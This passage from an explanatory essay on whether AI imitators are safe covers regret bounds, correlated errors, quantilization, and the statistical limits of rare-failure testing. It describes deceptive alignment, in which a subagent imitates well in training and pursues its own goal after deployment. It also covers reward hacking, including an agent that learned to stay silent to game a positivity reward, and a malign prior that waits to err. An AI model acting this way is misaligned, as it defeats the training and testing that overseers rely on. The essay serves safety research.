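If the imitator can also move the company's $50 million reserves, the stakes are $50 million. Even with immediate retraining, the bound is $50 million multiplied by $\sqrt{T}$. The company can't lose more than it has, so the bound doesn't rule out any possible loss. Running the system for longer doesn't help, because $\rho k\sqrt{T}$ is never less than $\rho$.

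Distribution shift is much less of a problem for the routine claims. When the company switches banks, the imitator may mishandle the new website for a while, but these mistakes go into its training data, and each does so little harm that the total harm from adapting is small. The developers don't have to foresee the new situations if the network can learn to handle them and somebody can recognise the mistakes. But if clicking through a fraud warning sends away the reserves, the first mistake ends the process that would have corrected it. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) calls the problem hopeless for an agent that learns purely by trial and error, because any action it hasn't tried could be a disaster.

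Developers can try to make a setting low-stakes by restricting what the AI can do. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how a company might argue that an AI system doing AI research for it is safe. One copy of the system answers questions but can't run code. Another runs experiments in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre.

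The system learns from debates between two AIs, with people as judges, and it keeps training during deployment. Although it isn't an imitator, the argument has the same structure, since training limits the share of bad outputs and the restrictions limit how much harm they can do. Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can yet make a strong case on this basis. They list several unsolved problems, and the argument doesn't yet cover high-stakes uses.

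### Christiano's caveats

The usual proof of the $\sqrt{T}$ bound requires the loss to be *convex*, or roughly bowl-shaped, so that moving downhill always leads to the lowest point. A neural network's loss isn't convex in its parameters. Christiano expects a similar bound to hold anyway, if we compare the network with the best model that training could realistically find. He said the experiments he knew of were broadly consistent with this, but that he would change his mind if others weren't.

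The argument also assumes that we can calculate $U_t$ exactly. Often we can't, because nobody may know for years whether a decision was right. For an imitator, the worker's recorded answers replace $U_t$, so the guarantee is only as good as those answers.

Serious harm can build up in small steps this way. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change must happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. AI could still do great damage there if people couldn't understand what it was doing. In the expenses office, the imitator might gradually move the company's purchases to an unreliable supplier. If each change looks reasonable to the worker who checks it, every recorded answer will be an approval, and retraining won't correct anything.

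### When every copy makes the same mistake

Letting copies of the imitator vote on each decision can also lower the stakes, but a commenter on the FAQ pointed out that this protects against errors only if they are rare and independent. If an AI misunderstands the world, its errors are more likely to be correlated.

Suppose a payment goes out only if three copies approve it, and each copy wrongly approves 1% of fraudulent payments. If the errors are independent, one fraudulent payment in a million gets through. If all three copies wrongly approve the same 1%, one in 100 gets through, and adding more copies doesn't lower the rate. If only a tenth of each copy's errors are shared, about one in 1,000 gets through, which is still 1,000 times the rate for independent errors. Testing the copies one at a time would show a 1% error rate in all three cases.

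Copies of one trained network have identical parameters, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Sampling their actions separately helps only with errors that depend on chance. Separately trained imitators may differ more, but if they learned from the same recordings, their data has the same gaps.

Sharing a model among many copies also lengthens the delay before retraining, measured in decisions. If 1,000 copies each make 500 decisions a day and retrain overnight, the delay $k$ is 500,000 decisions. If every decision were a $2 mistake, the mistakes could cost $1 million before anyone corrects them.

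Redundancy may not even reduce $\rho$. Suppose that moving the reserves requires two approvals in sequence. Once the imitator has wrongly given the first, $50 million is at stake in the second decision, even though the first seems to have no stakes because an aligned model would refuse the second. $\rho$ has to cover every situation that the imitator can reach, including those that follow its own mistakes, so it is still $50 million. A copy that wrongly gave the first approval may well give the second for the same reason.

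## What could make the errors fall at the worst moments?

If the expenses imitator made one mistake a year, at random among its 125,000 decisions a year, it would mishandle the annual transfer of the company's reserves about once in 125,000 years. If the mistake always fell on the transfer, the average error would be the same, but the company would lose its reserves within a year. Anyone who expects a low-error imitator to cause a catastrophe therefore has to explain why its errors would fall on high-stakes decisions.

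Emergencies seldom appear in recordings, so an imitator learns less about them than about routine claims. This partly explains why its errors could fall at the worst moments, but ignorance alone doesn't explain why it would take the most harmful action. An imitator that doesn't recognise a crisis might just as well freeze or do whatever it did yesterday.

### Incompetence and misdirected competence

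In 2018 Christiano distinguished two ways an AI system can fail. In a *benign* failure, the system meets a new situation, doesn't know how to handle it and performs badly. In a *malign* failure, it keeps acting competently but pursues a goal nobody intended. Clicking through an unfamiliar fraud warning would be benign in this sense, even if it ruined the company. An imitator would be failing malignly if it processed claims perfectly until someone trusted it with the reserves, then diverted the reserves toward a goal of its own.

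Like security holes, benign failures can be disastrous when the stakes are high, and an attacker can exploit them by setting up the situation the system handles worst. But they don't systematically push the world away from what people want. Christiano doubted that anyone could eliminate them in the worst case, or needed to. He thought malign failures were less likely and might be avoidable. Malign failures matter more here because a system that pursues a goal has a reason to wait to act until it can succeed, and the stakes are usually high at that point.

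In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) reply to six arguments about how training for pure prediction might lead to a malign failure. They conclude that an advanced imitator of humans would probably not take control of humanity and then cause or allow human extinction. This conclusion doesn't cover smaller catastrophes, such as a company losing its reserves. Three of the six arguments are the most relevant to when errors happen.

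### A planner without human limits

People choose actions by considering the consequences, so a flexible learner that imitates their decisions should end up with something like a planning process. Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, points out that this process probably won't match the human one exactly. A person may plan only so far ahead, or stop wanting more of something once they have enough. A learner that favours simple explanations might infer a planner without those limits, because leaving out a limit makes the description shorter. An unlimited planner would have reason to acquire power, which helps with almost any goal.

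Suppose the limits take 10 bits to describe, and the learner halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit. The unlimited planner then starts with 1,024 times the weight of the limited one. But if the unlimited planner would take a certain kind of opportunity half the time and the human never does, each such opportunity halves its relative weight. Ten of them make the two weights equal, and any more favor the limited planner.

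Cohen and Hutter think the data overwhelmingly contradict the hypothesis that people plan without limit. Even very thorough human work, such as agonising over the wording of a paper for hours, is easy to tell apart from taking over the world to guarantee the result. The learner also has to fit all its data with one model, and a model in which people act like people in most contexts and like perfect planners in a few would be cumbersome. If a small change to a hypothesis makes it fit better, a good learning algorithm will probably make that change.

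Krueger called a similar reply a very good argument when someone put it to him online. But he was picturing a neural network that discovers planning in a sudden leap and only later learns the restrictions that make the planning human, with a dangerous period in between. That period would be a problem if developers deployed the network too early, but less so during behaviour cloning, when the network only predicts recorded actions and doesn't carry any out. He also noted that small mistakes in imitating a planner might be harmless, and he was very unsure how much the issue matters.

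The reply works best when the recordings show people passing up chances to gain power. An office worker passes up many small ones, such as keeping a copy of a colleague's password. But an unlimited planner might pass these up too, because the gain is small and somebody might notice. If the two planners act alike throughout the recordings, the learner can choose between them only by which is simpler.

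Yudkowsky made the related point in 2023 that an imitator that can simulate people reasoning about means and ends must contain the ability to reason that way. Cohen and Hutter answer that working out a plan is different from carrying it out. If the imitator simulates a manager planning to order computers by email, no computers arrive unless the imitator sends the emails, and it sends them only if it predicts that the demonstrator would.

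### A hypothesis that waits

In 2016 Christiano described how a predictor might go wrong even if it reasons flawlessly from its data. He was discussing the *universal prior*, which includes every program that could generate the data and gives shorter programs more weight. Some short programs compute the history of a whole universe, and intelligent life might evolve in some of those universes. Beings there might guess that a predictor somewhere else is running programs like the one that computes their universe to make important decisions. They could then try to make their universe's output match that predictor's data for a long time, and insert a mistake when it would benefit them. According to Cohen and Hutter, Christiano thinks this argument is only possibly correct for the AI systems that people will build.

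The problem in this story applies to any waiting hypothesis, meaning one that predicts perfectly until a critical moment and then makes a mistake. Like the hypothesis that was wrong only about the fraud warning, it agrees with the true hypothesis until then, so earlier data can't change their relative weights. If the waiting hypothesis takes 10 more bits to describe than the true one, an imitator that samples its actions will make that mistake with probability at most about 0.1%. If it takes 10 fewer bits and no other hypothesis has much weight, the probability is 99.9%. Even then, the mistake adds only 6.9 nats to the imitator's total error, well within a Bayesian bound on that total.

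The dispute is therefore about which explanation is shorter. Christiano argued that the honest explanation is already long, because it has to specify the laws of physics and where in the universe the data comes from, such as one particular camera. He thought a competing explanation could be shorter. Cohen and Hutter reply that the intelligent beings would have to pick out the same camera, which adds the same length to the hypothesis that includes them. The beings would be choosing from some collection of worlds worth influencing, and a hypothesis that chose from that collection directly, without the beings, would be simpler. Cohen and Hutter add that if including intelligent beings did shorten the explanation, we ought to accept that kind of explanation for our own observations too.

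Christiano and Cohen argued about this online in 2021. Cohen's main objection was that the inhabitants of a simulated universe couldn't know how the program reads its output from their world, so they couldn't control that output. Christiano replied that they could try many possible channels with little loss. A civilisation that made the attempt with a probability of 1% would lose only 7 bits.

*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, by a former sceptic, takes a middle position. The universal prior doesn't take into account that the predictor is running on a computer inside the world, so it assigns a low probability to its data coming from a sensor on an inhabited planet rather than, say, from inside a star. Beings who only care about influencing decision-makers would help to explain why the data comes from such a sensor. But their universe would have to be simple, produce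 intelligent life fairly early and have enormous computing power, and its inhabitants would have to care a lot about other universes. The hypothesis that includes these beings would also lose weight whenever an important moment passed without interference. The post concludes that the universal prior probably isn't malign in practice.

A hypothesis with goals of its own can predict well on average, stay far below the limit on total prediction error, and still choose when to be wrong. One reader made this point in the comments, replying to another who had cited the limit as a reason not to worry about such hypotheses. But nobody can run the universal prior, so the question for a real imitator is whether training a neural network would produce anything that behaves like a hypothesis waiting to make its errors.

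### A subagent with nothing to do

*Deceptive alignment* could make the errors fall at the worst moments. Hubinger and colleagues described and named it in 2019 in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. In the version that Cohen and Hutter discuss, training produces a *subagent*, a part of the network that selects outputs to serve some goal. The subagent has a model of its own situation, including the fact that training will change its parameters if its outputs differ from a human's. It therefore imitates well during training to protect its goal, and acts on the goal after deployment. Its training error can be as low as an honest imitator's. Hubinger and colleagues argue that this could happen, but don't claim that it is the more likely outcome.

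Cohen and Hutter point out that the 2019 examples involve reinforcement learning, although Hubinger thinks the conclusion applies to any kind of training. They also doubt that a subagent inside an imitator would form the beliefs the argument requires. The subagent exists only because it helps with the next prediction, so it can treat its world as a computation that ends when that prediction is made. It never observes its choices affecting anything outside the network. Believing that it runs on a machine on Earth and will persist through later updates would add complexity without improving any prediction.

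Language models train on text about how people build AI, so the relevant facts are available to them. Cohen and Hutter accept that a subagent might need a detailed model of the outside world, but they dispute that it would have any reason to model its own effects on it.

Their other objection is that training would gradually erase the subagent. Gradient descent, the usual way of training a network, adjusts each parameter slightly to make the recorded human action more probable. During training, the subagent's only job is to approve the output of the part of the network that predicts humans. "A rock could do that," they write, so its parameters would be more useful doing something else. They give the example of a network that learned to recognise both pictures and music. If developers stop training it on music, that skill fades as the parameters adapt to pictures. The subagent couldn't stop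 its own parameters from being repurposed in the same way. It can only approve or not approve, which gives it almost no control over how a huge number of parameters change.

How quickly this happens may depend on how often the subagent interferes. Suppose it blocks the human prediction with a small probability $\delta$, and the network then outputs something no human would. The log loss is $-\ln(1-\delta)$. If $z$ is the log-odds of approval, so that $\delta = 1/(1+e^{z})$, the slope of the loss with respect to $z$ is $-\delta$. Any parameter that affects the output only through the decision to approve therefore gets an adjustment scaled by $\delta$. This factor is a million times smaller for a subagent that blocks one prediction in a billion than for one that blocks one in a thousand.

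The loss puts almost no direct pressure on a subagent that behaves perfectly. Only random drift, techniques that shrink unneeded parameters, or the rest of the network putting the same parameters to better use could wear the subagent away. These effects could well be strong enough, but that depends on the network. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that their argument isn't conclusive, and that it becomes more complicated when the subagent shares parameters with the part that predicts the human.

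Christiano argued in 2018 that gradient descent makes a network intelligent only in ways that improve its performance on the training data, so a malign failure has to use machinery that is also active during training. This counts against a subagent that stays idle during training, but not against planning machinery that normally predicts people and could also serve another goal. Developers can deliberately plant hidden behaviour in a network, but that wouldn't show that ordinary training produces it.

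### A conspicuously poor imitation

Cohen and Hutter also argue more generally that an imitator that took total control over humanity and allowed its extinction would be an extremely poor imitation of anyone. No human has ever gained such control, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. Training pushes an imitator towards being indistinguishable from a person, so Cohen and Hutter think anyone who predicts such an outcome needs an unusually rigorous argument.

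This argument is weaker for a one-time failure in a situation outside the training data, because the measured error doesn't cover such situations. A ruinous action there would be easy to distinguish from human behaviour afterwards, but the developers would have had no measurement of the risk beforehand.

The argument can still hold if the imitator generalises well. A billion human decisions are strong evidence about what people are like, and they aren't evidence that people become tyrants in unfamiliar situations. Taking over the world would also require many actions that no human has taken. If the imitator had an independent 1% chance of taking each one, it would complete even ten in a row about once in $10^{20}$ attempts.

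That answer is convincing if the worry is that random errors will add up to a takeover, but less so if one error makes the next more likely. An imitator predicts each action from everything before it, including its own actions, so once it has taken several actions that no human would take, the most likely next action may be another of the same kind. It may also take only one or two actions to send away a company's reserves.

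In a 2024 online discussion of Cohen and Hutter's argument, a commenter objected that no human has taken over the world because none has been able to, so we have no data on what people would do if they could. The commenter thought imitators were probably safe, but mainly because they wouldn't be powerful enough, which is a poor basis for safety in the long run. Another reader replied that most people stop wanting more power at some point, and that hardly anyone would want humanity to die out. The objection weakens the claim that an accurate imitator wouldn't take control. It doesn't weaken the claim that the imitator wouldn't then choose extinction, but a permanent dictatorship would still be a catastrophe.

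Human ignorance also provides some protection. In a 2022 short story, Gwern Branwen imagined an AI that interprets its own recent actions as the origin story of a superintelligent AI and continues in character. Cohen and Hutter reply that no human author knows how to take over the world, so an accurate continuation of the story wouldn't contain a plan that works. But this protection weakens when developers train an imitator to do better than people.

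### Searching an imitator for reward

Developers usually want more than imitation, so they train the imitator further by reinforcement learning. An online critic of a safety plan that relied on Cohen and Hutter's conclusion gave an example from Pac-Man. If an agent first imitates players who are nice to the ghosts, and then trains to maximise its score, it will soon stop being nice to them. Cohen and Hutter themselves think that advanced reinforcement learners are much more dangerous than imitators.

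This kind of training can select the worst errors even if the imitator contains no hidden planner. Christiano noted that benign and malign failures become harder to distinguish when a system predicts what a person wants and then searches every possible strategy for the one that best satisfies its prediction. Even if the prediction is only slightly wrong, the search will favour strategies that exploit the mistake.

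The usual safeguard is a KL penalty, and its effect depends on how large it is compared with the reward. Let $\pi_0(y)$ be the probability that the imitator produces output $y$, let $R(y)$ be the reward, and let $\beta$ be the size of the penalty for each nat of KL divergence. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the policy with the best balance of reward and penalty:

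$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

The imitator's probabilities remain, but each is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with reward. Suppose the imitator has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a ruinous output, and this output earns 10 more units of reward than any other, all of which earn the same. The result depends very sharply on the penalty:

| Penalty per nat ($\beta$) | Chance of the ruinous output | KL divergence from the imitator (nats) |
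|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 6.7 million | 0.0000006 |
| 1 | 1 in 45,000 | 0.0002 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 6.1 |
| 0.4 | 98.6% | 20.4 |

A developer who halved the penalty from 1 to 0.5 would raise the risk from remote to one in three. An output that is rare under the imitator becomes common if its reward is high enough, even if the reward doesn't reflect what the developer wants.

The penalty also measures a policy's divergence from the imitator, although its divergence from the demonstrator is what matters. If the imitator occasionally does something the demonstrator never does, a policy can have zero divergence from the imitator and infinite divergence from the demonstrator.

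### After something unprecedented

In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and Russell prove that this gap can be very large. Their imitator is a Bayesian mixture of all computable hypotheses about a trusted demonstrator. After a simple, unprecedented event, a policy can earn nearly the highest possible reward while diverging little from this imitator, however safe the demonstrator was.

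In the expenses office, the event might be the first invoice in a new currency. The proof constructs an altered copy of each hypothesis about the worker. The copy predicts the same actions as the original until such an invoice arrives, and then predicts reward-maximising actions. Before the event, the two make identical predictions, so training data can't lower the copy's weight relative to the original's. The copy's program needs $\Delta$ extra bits to describe the event, the reward and a search for high-reward actions, so the copy has at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the original.

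Together, the altered copies give the reward-maximising policy at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the imitator's weight once the event occurs. That policy's total divergence from the imitator is then at most $\Delta\ln 2$ nats, however many decisions follow. If $\Delta$ is 100 bits, the limit is 69 nats, or an average of 0.00007 nats per decision over the next million decisions.

These altered copies are like the waiting hypothesis in Christiano's argument, but they can be dangerous even with little weight. A pure imitator would almost never follow a hypothesis with a weight of $2^{-30}$, about one in a billion. An optimiser can follow it every time with a KL divergence from the imitator of about 21 nats. Cohen and Hutter can therefore argue that such hypotheses are too unlikely to matter for an imitator and, with their co-authors, consistently warn about reinforcement learning on top of one.

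More training data barely helps. It means the learner has already seen some simple events that would otherwise have been new, but the complexity of the simplest new event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. The paper suggests comparing the simplest unprecedented event of your past month with the simplest one of your second month of life. Developers of self-driving cars face a practical version of this problem, since new road conditions keep turning up even with enormous datasets.

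The theorem describes an ideal imitator that nobody can compute. $\Delta$ also includes the length of a possibly long number that depends on the imitator's history and the target reward. The theorem proves that a high-reward policy exists within the limit, but not that training would find it. Such a policy is dangerous only if the reward leaves out something important, for example when an agent could get the most reward by taking control of how people award it.

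A limit on total variation would be worse than the KL limit. If an optimiser may change the probability of any event by up to one percentage point, it can add that whole point to the action with the highest reward, even if that is an action that a perfect imitator would never take and a finite KL limit would rule out.

### The teacher who stopped talking

The researchers also tested a real language model, the base version of Mixtral 8x7B. In each 256-token conversation, one copy played a student, and an agent that started from the same model played the teacher. A separate program rated how positive each of the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that rating as its reward. The researchers gave the agent a fixed budget of 10 or 20 nats of total divergence from the original model instead of a penalty. The larger budget averages less than 0.08 nats per token.

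With a divergence budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student said nothing in return, and each empty reply counted as neutral, giving a reward of 0.5. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit more replies into each conversation. It used much of its budget on the first few silent turns. After that, the original model predicted more silence, so staying silent added very little to the divergence. Agents with 10 nats also fell silent, but less consistently.

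Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared pairs of transcripts and rated the original model's teaching better than the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time and better than the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time. Lengthening the conversations without increasing the budget lowered the average divergence per token, but silence stayed about as common with a 10-nat budget and became more common with a 20-nat budget.

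A divergence of 10 nats corresponds roughly to behaviour that the original model would produce once in 22,000 conversations. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in response to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the agent moved further from real human behaviour than from the original model, which imitates that behaviour.

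The experiment shows that a few unusual actions at the start can change an entire run, with later actions adding little improbability. A long series of inhuman actions may therefore be much more probable than it would be if each were an independent error. But silence is not a catastrophe, and the experiment doesn't show that high-reward behaviour is simple in general, which the theorem's proof requires. As a remedy, the researchers propose starting from an imitator that asks for help when plausible hypotheses disagree.

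### Rare and extreme rewards

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the reward as true utility plus an error. Even a perfect imitator can be a poor anchor if that error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential.

Suppose that, under the imitator, the chance of an error larger than $t$ is $1/t^2$. Errors above a million then occur once in a trillion outputs. A policy that produces them once in 100,000 outputs raises the expected reward by at least 10, but its divergence from the imitator is only 0.00015 nats. If it instead produces errors above a billion once in 100 million outputs, the expected reward still rises by at least 10, and the divergence falls to 0.0000002 nats. A KL limit, however strict, therefore can't cap the expected reward. If the chance of an error above $t$ were $e^{-t}$ instead,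 raising the expected reward by at least 10 in this way would require a divergence of about 10 nats for any large $t$.

A policy like this nearly always behaves almost exactly like the imitator, but very rarely does something that the reward wildly overvalues. Kwa and colleagues prove that its average utility can be no better than the imitator's. That result is weaker than the word "catastrophic" in their paper's title suggests, since rare outputs with absurdly high rewards might be harmless nonsense. But if one of them is ruinous, a small KL divergence won't prevent it.

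If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true utility, and utility has no upper limit, gradually relaxing the penalty makes utility rise without limit. The researchers acknowledge that independence is probably unrealistic. They examined two open reward models from that period and found mostly light tails, although one result was ambiguous. They also searched for inputs with unusually high rewards. Using the highest-reward input 1% of the time would have required a divergence of 13 nats and raised the average reward by only about 0.02.

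Capping the reward would remove the heavy tail, but it wouldn't fix the problem that Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and Russell identified, because their theorem already assumes a reward between 0 and 1. In their setting, the optimiser exploits the imitator's uncertainty about new situations, rather than errors in the reward as in Kwa and colleagues' work.

### Sampling from the best one per cent

Jessica Taylor proposed *quantilization*, a method that limits both kinds of exploitation. A quantilizer ranks the imitator's possible actions by expected utility, using a utility function written by the developers. It then picks at random from the top fraction $q$, keeping the imitator's relative probabilities. This is pure imitation when $q$ is 1, and it approaches ordinary maximisation as $q$ shrinks towards zero.

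Let $D(a)$ be the imitator's probability of action $a$, and let $h(a)\ge 0$ be harm that the utility function fails to count. Choosing from the top fraction multiplies the probability of each action there by $1/q$ and removes the rest, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[h]\;=\;\frac{1}{q}\sum_{a\,\in\,\text{top }q}D(a)\,h(a)\;\le\;\frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{D}[h]$$

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that choosing from the top 10% gives an expected loss at most 10 times that of following the original distribution, and choosing from the top 1% at most 100 times. Suppose the imitator has a one-in-a-million chance of sending the $50 million reserves to a stranger, an expected loss of $50. If it chooses from the top 1% ($q$ = 1%), the chance is at most one in 10,000 and the expected loss at most $5,000, even if the utility function ranks that transfer as the best action.

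Limiting an optimiser's KL divergence from the imitator gives much less protection than using a quantilizer with the same divergence. A quantilizer with $q$ at 1% has a divergence of $\ln 100$, or 4.6 nats, and can raise the probability of a one-in-a-billion action to at most one in 10 million. An optimiser limited only to 4.6 nats can raise it to about 25%. The quantilizer limits the increase for every action separately, but KL divergence is an average over actions, so the optimiser can use the whole limit on one of them.

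*When to use quantilization* explains why this is the best possible guarantee of its kind. If a policy makes some action much more likely than the imitator does, that action might cause all the uncounted harm. The guarantee assumes that the uncounted effects are harmful. If they could also be hugely beneficial, a quantilizer might remove rare actions that do a lot of good, and only pure imitation would have a guarantee.

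Quantilizers also do badly when they make many decisions in a row. With $q$ at 10%, each choice can make an action 10 times more likely, so a particular sequence of six actions can become a million times more likely. Choosing from the top 10% of complete plans would keep the factor at 10, but the system would then have to evaluate whole plans in advance.

A quantilizer that chooses from the top 1% of the imitator's complete runs can also multiply the imitator's own risk of catastrophe by up to 100. If the imitator's total divergence from a demonstrator who never causes a catastrophe is 0.01 nats, its own risk could be as high as 1%. All of its catastrophic runs might then be in the top 1%, and the quantilizer would cause a catastrophe every time.

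## Can testing rule out a failure this rare?

A developer could put the imitator in a simulated office, let it make many decisions and count the catastrophes. If it causes none, the failure rate is probably low. But an imitator that will make a billion decisions needs a failure rate far lower than most tests can demonstrate.

### Three divided by the number of tests

Suppose each test has the same chance $r$ of failure, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no failures in $n$ tests is then $(1-r)^n$. Testers who want 95% confidence can rule out any rate that would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they can't rule out satisfies

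$$(1-r)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad r\;\approx\;\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\;\approx\;\frac{3}{n}$$

If a system passes *n* tests without a failure, its failure rate is probably below 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 3,000 such tests, the rate is probably below one in a thousand, and after a million, below three in a million.

A failure rate of three in a million would mean 3,000 failures in a billion decisions. A billion clean tests would still not rule out a rate that produces an average of three failures in that many decisions, with a 95% chance of at least one. For the chance of any failure to be below 1%, the rate must be under one in 100 billion. Demonstrating that takes 300 billion clean tests, which is 300 times the number of decisions the imitator will make in use.

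A single failure during testing raises the bound from $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$. If the developers then fix the fault, they have a new system, and the old tests may not apply to it. If the checkers notice only half of all failures, the bound is $6/n$ even when they report none. And if a million test decisions come from 1,000 long runs, and failure depends on something that stays the same throughout a run, the effective $n$ is closer to 1,000 than to a million.

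The true rate may be far below the bound, or zero, but a million tests without a failure can barely distinguish a rate of zero from a rate of one in 100 million. A system with a rate of zero is certain to pass them all, and a system with a rate of one in 100 million has a 99% chance of doing so. Over a billion decisions, the latter would produce about ten failures. Anyone who is confident that the rate is zero must be relying on something besides the tests, such as an argument about how the system works.

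Comparing two systems is difficult for the same reason. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) fine-tuned a language model to write code that compares two secret passwords without its running time revealing anything about them. In 2,000 attempts each, the original and fine-tuned models typically make no mistakes. The rule of three then gives both the same upper limit on the failure rate, 0.15%, so the test can't show whether the fine-tuning helped. It took a few hundred thousand attempts to find out by counting failures.

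### Aircraft and self-driving cars

Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. A common target for the most critical aircraft software is one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. By the rule of three, demonstrating that software meets this target would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Ten thousand copies running at once would still need 34 years. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) concluded that testing can't establish failure rates this low.

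As a shortcut, they also considered having several teams write the same program separately and multiplying the failure rates. This works only if the programs fail independently, and showing that to the required accuracy is as hard as testing the whole system. Copies of an imitator that vote on a payment have the same problem.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to Safety* that a fleet of self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are no worse than the American average at the time, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

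Testing an office imitator is easier because simulated decisions are cheap and can run in parallel. If each decision cost a tenth of a cent, 300 billion would cost $300 million, which a large company could afford. But the testers would also need a way to judge every outcome correctly, and the simulation would have to resemble the real office closely enough for the results to apply.

### A bound for one distribution

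The rule of three applies only to situations drawn in the same way as the tests. If the developers test the expenses imitator on the old bank's website, they learn little, even from a million clean tests, about how it handles the fraud warning, which is a million times more common on the new bank's website.

One response is to make tests as much like real use as possible. OpenAI now tests a new model before release by replaying earlier conversations through it. According to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, coverage then depends mostly on running enough conversations and having a good way to spot misbehaviour in them. The method also removes most of the cues a model could use to recognise a test, and the company can check its predictions against what happens after release. But Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails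 in Black-Box Language Models* that the method loses precision when the behaviour is very rare. Old conversations may also be a poor guide if people start using the new model for different work.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

Sometimes we can estimate the probability of an event without waiting for it to happen. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the Alignment Research Center, sets out a research programme for doing this with AI systems. The programme addresses the worst-case failures that Paul Christiano, the centre's founder, had left as an open problem.

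The programme starts with an AI system, a distribution of inputs and a *catastrophe detector*, which is a second program that flags catastrophic outputs. The goal is to estimate how often the detector would go off, even if nobody can find an input that sets it off. Suppose it goes off only when 20 internal features of the network are all active, and each is active on 1% of inputs. If the features are independent, the probability is $0.01^{20}$, or $10^{-40}$, which is too small to measure by sampling in practice.

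The weak point is the assumption that the features are independent. If the 20 features always became active together, the true probability would be 1%, and the estimate would be wrong by 38 orders of magnitude. The centre gives a similar example of a network that computes the same complicated quantity twice and checks whether the answers match. They always do, but an estimator that models one layer at a time, and keeps no record of how the first answer was computed, puts the probability of a match at 50%.

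The centre doesn't think the estimates have to be very accurate. A system that behaves well only because it suspects a test will occasionally misjudge whether it is in one, so its chance of a catastrophic action should be much higher than an honest system's, even if both are tiny. An estimator would only have to be accurate enough to distinguish the two. This assumes the detector has some chance of recognising the catastrophe, and the centre admits it doesn't yet know how to build a good enough one.

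### A contest between estimators

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested several methods of estimating the probability of rare events, using events whose probabilities they could check. They fed very small language models, with one to four layers, random text of eight kinds, such as strings of Spanish words or Python code. Each event was a model picking one particular token as its top choice for the next token. By running each model on more than four billion inputs, they found tokens for which this probability was between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then used each method to estimate these probabilities with only 65,536 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to be useful.

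Two of the methods used *importance sampling*, which tests the situations most likely to cause a failure more often than they occur, then corrects the estimate for this. Suppose the fraud warning appears in one in a billion real decisions, and a tester puts it in half of 1,000 tests. The warning is then 500 million times as common in the tests as in real decisions, so the tester counts each failure as two billionths of a failure. If the imitator clicks through all 500 warnings, the estimated failure rate is $500\times(2\times10^{-9})/1000$, or one in a billion, which is correct. But the tester has to know that fraud warnings are worth testing, or have a search method that finds them.

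Wu and Hilton's main alternative can work without finding a failure. It takes the network's internal state just before the last step, splits it into two parts, and combines the first part from every input with the second part from every other input. This turns 65,536 real states into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the method counts how many would produce the target token. The count is accurate only if the two parts vary independently.

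Importance sampling gave the best estimates, the recombining method came second, and both beat ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton still think methods that don't search for failures are worth developing, because some failures are practically impossible to find. For example, nobody can find an input that makes a good cryptographic hash function produce a chosen output, but the chance that a random input would do so is easy to estimate.

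That ranking partly depends on the scoring. Wu and Hilton used a score that gives an infinite penalty for an estimate of exactly zero, and many estimates were zero. They therefore first adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true answers, which a tester in practice wouldn't have. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, rescored the methods without this adjustment. Importance sampling often estimated zero for the rarest tokens because it had found no input that produced them. The recombining method tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens, which is the better error if a missed failure would be a catastrophe.

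Parulekar and Liu's own method divides a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, a one-in-a-billion event can be the last of nine steps, each with a probability of one in ten. The method keeps the samples closest to the event, makes variations on them, keeps the closest of those, and repeats. Its estimates were more accurate on average than the recombining method's, but less consistent across tokens. Some internal states it reaches may not correspond to any real text, and Parulekar and Liu say its estimates are not certified bounds.

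Eshra and colleagues apply the same step-by-step idea to prompts, using only a model's replies. They measured how often 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave extremely long answers, and some measurements took as few as 200 queries. The probabilities apply to prompts generated by their procedure, and they changed substantially when a different model supplied the procedure's vocabulary. Eshra and colleagues say these probabilities don't estimate how often the behaviour happens in real use.

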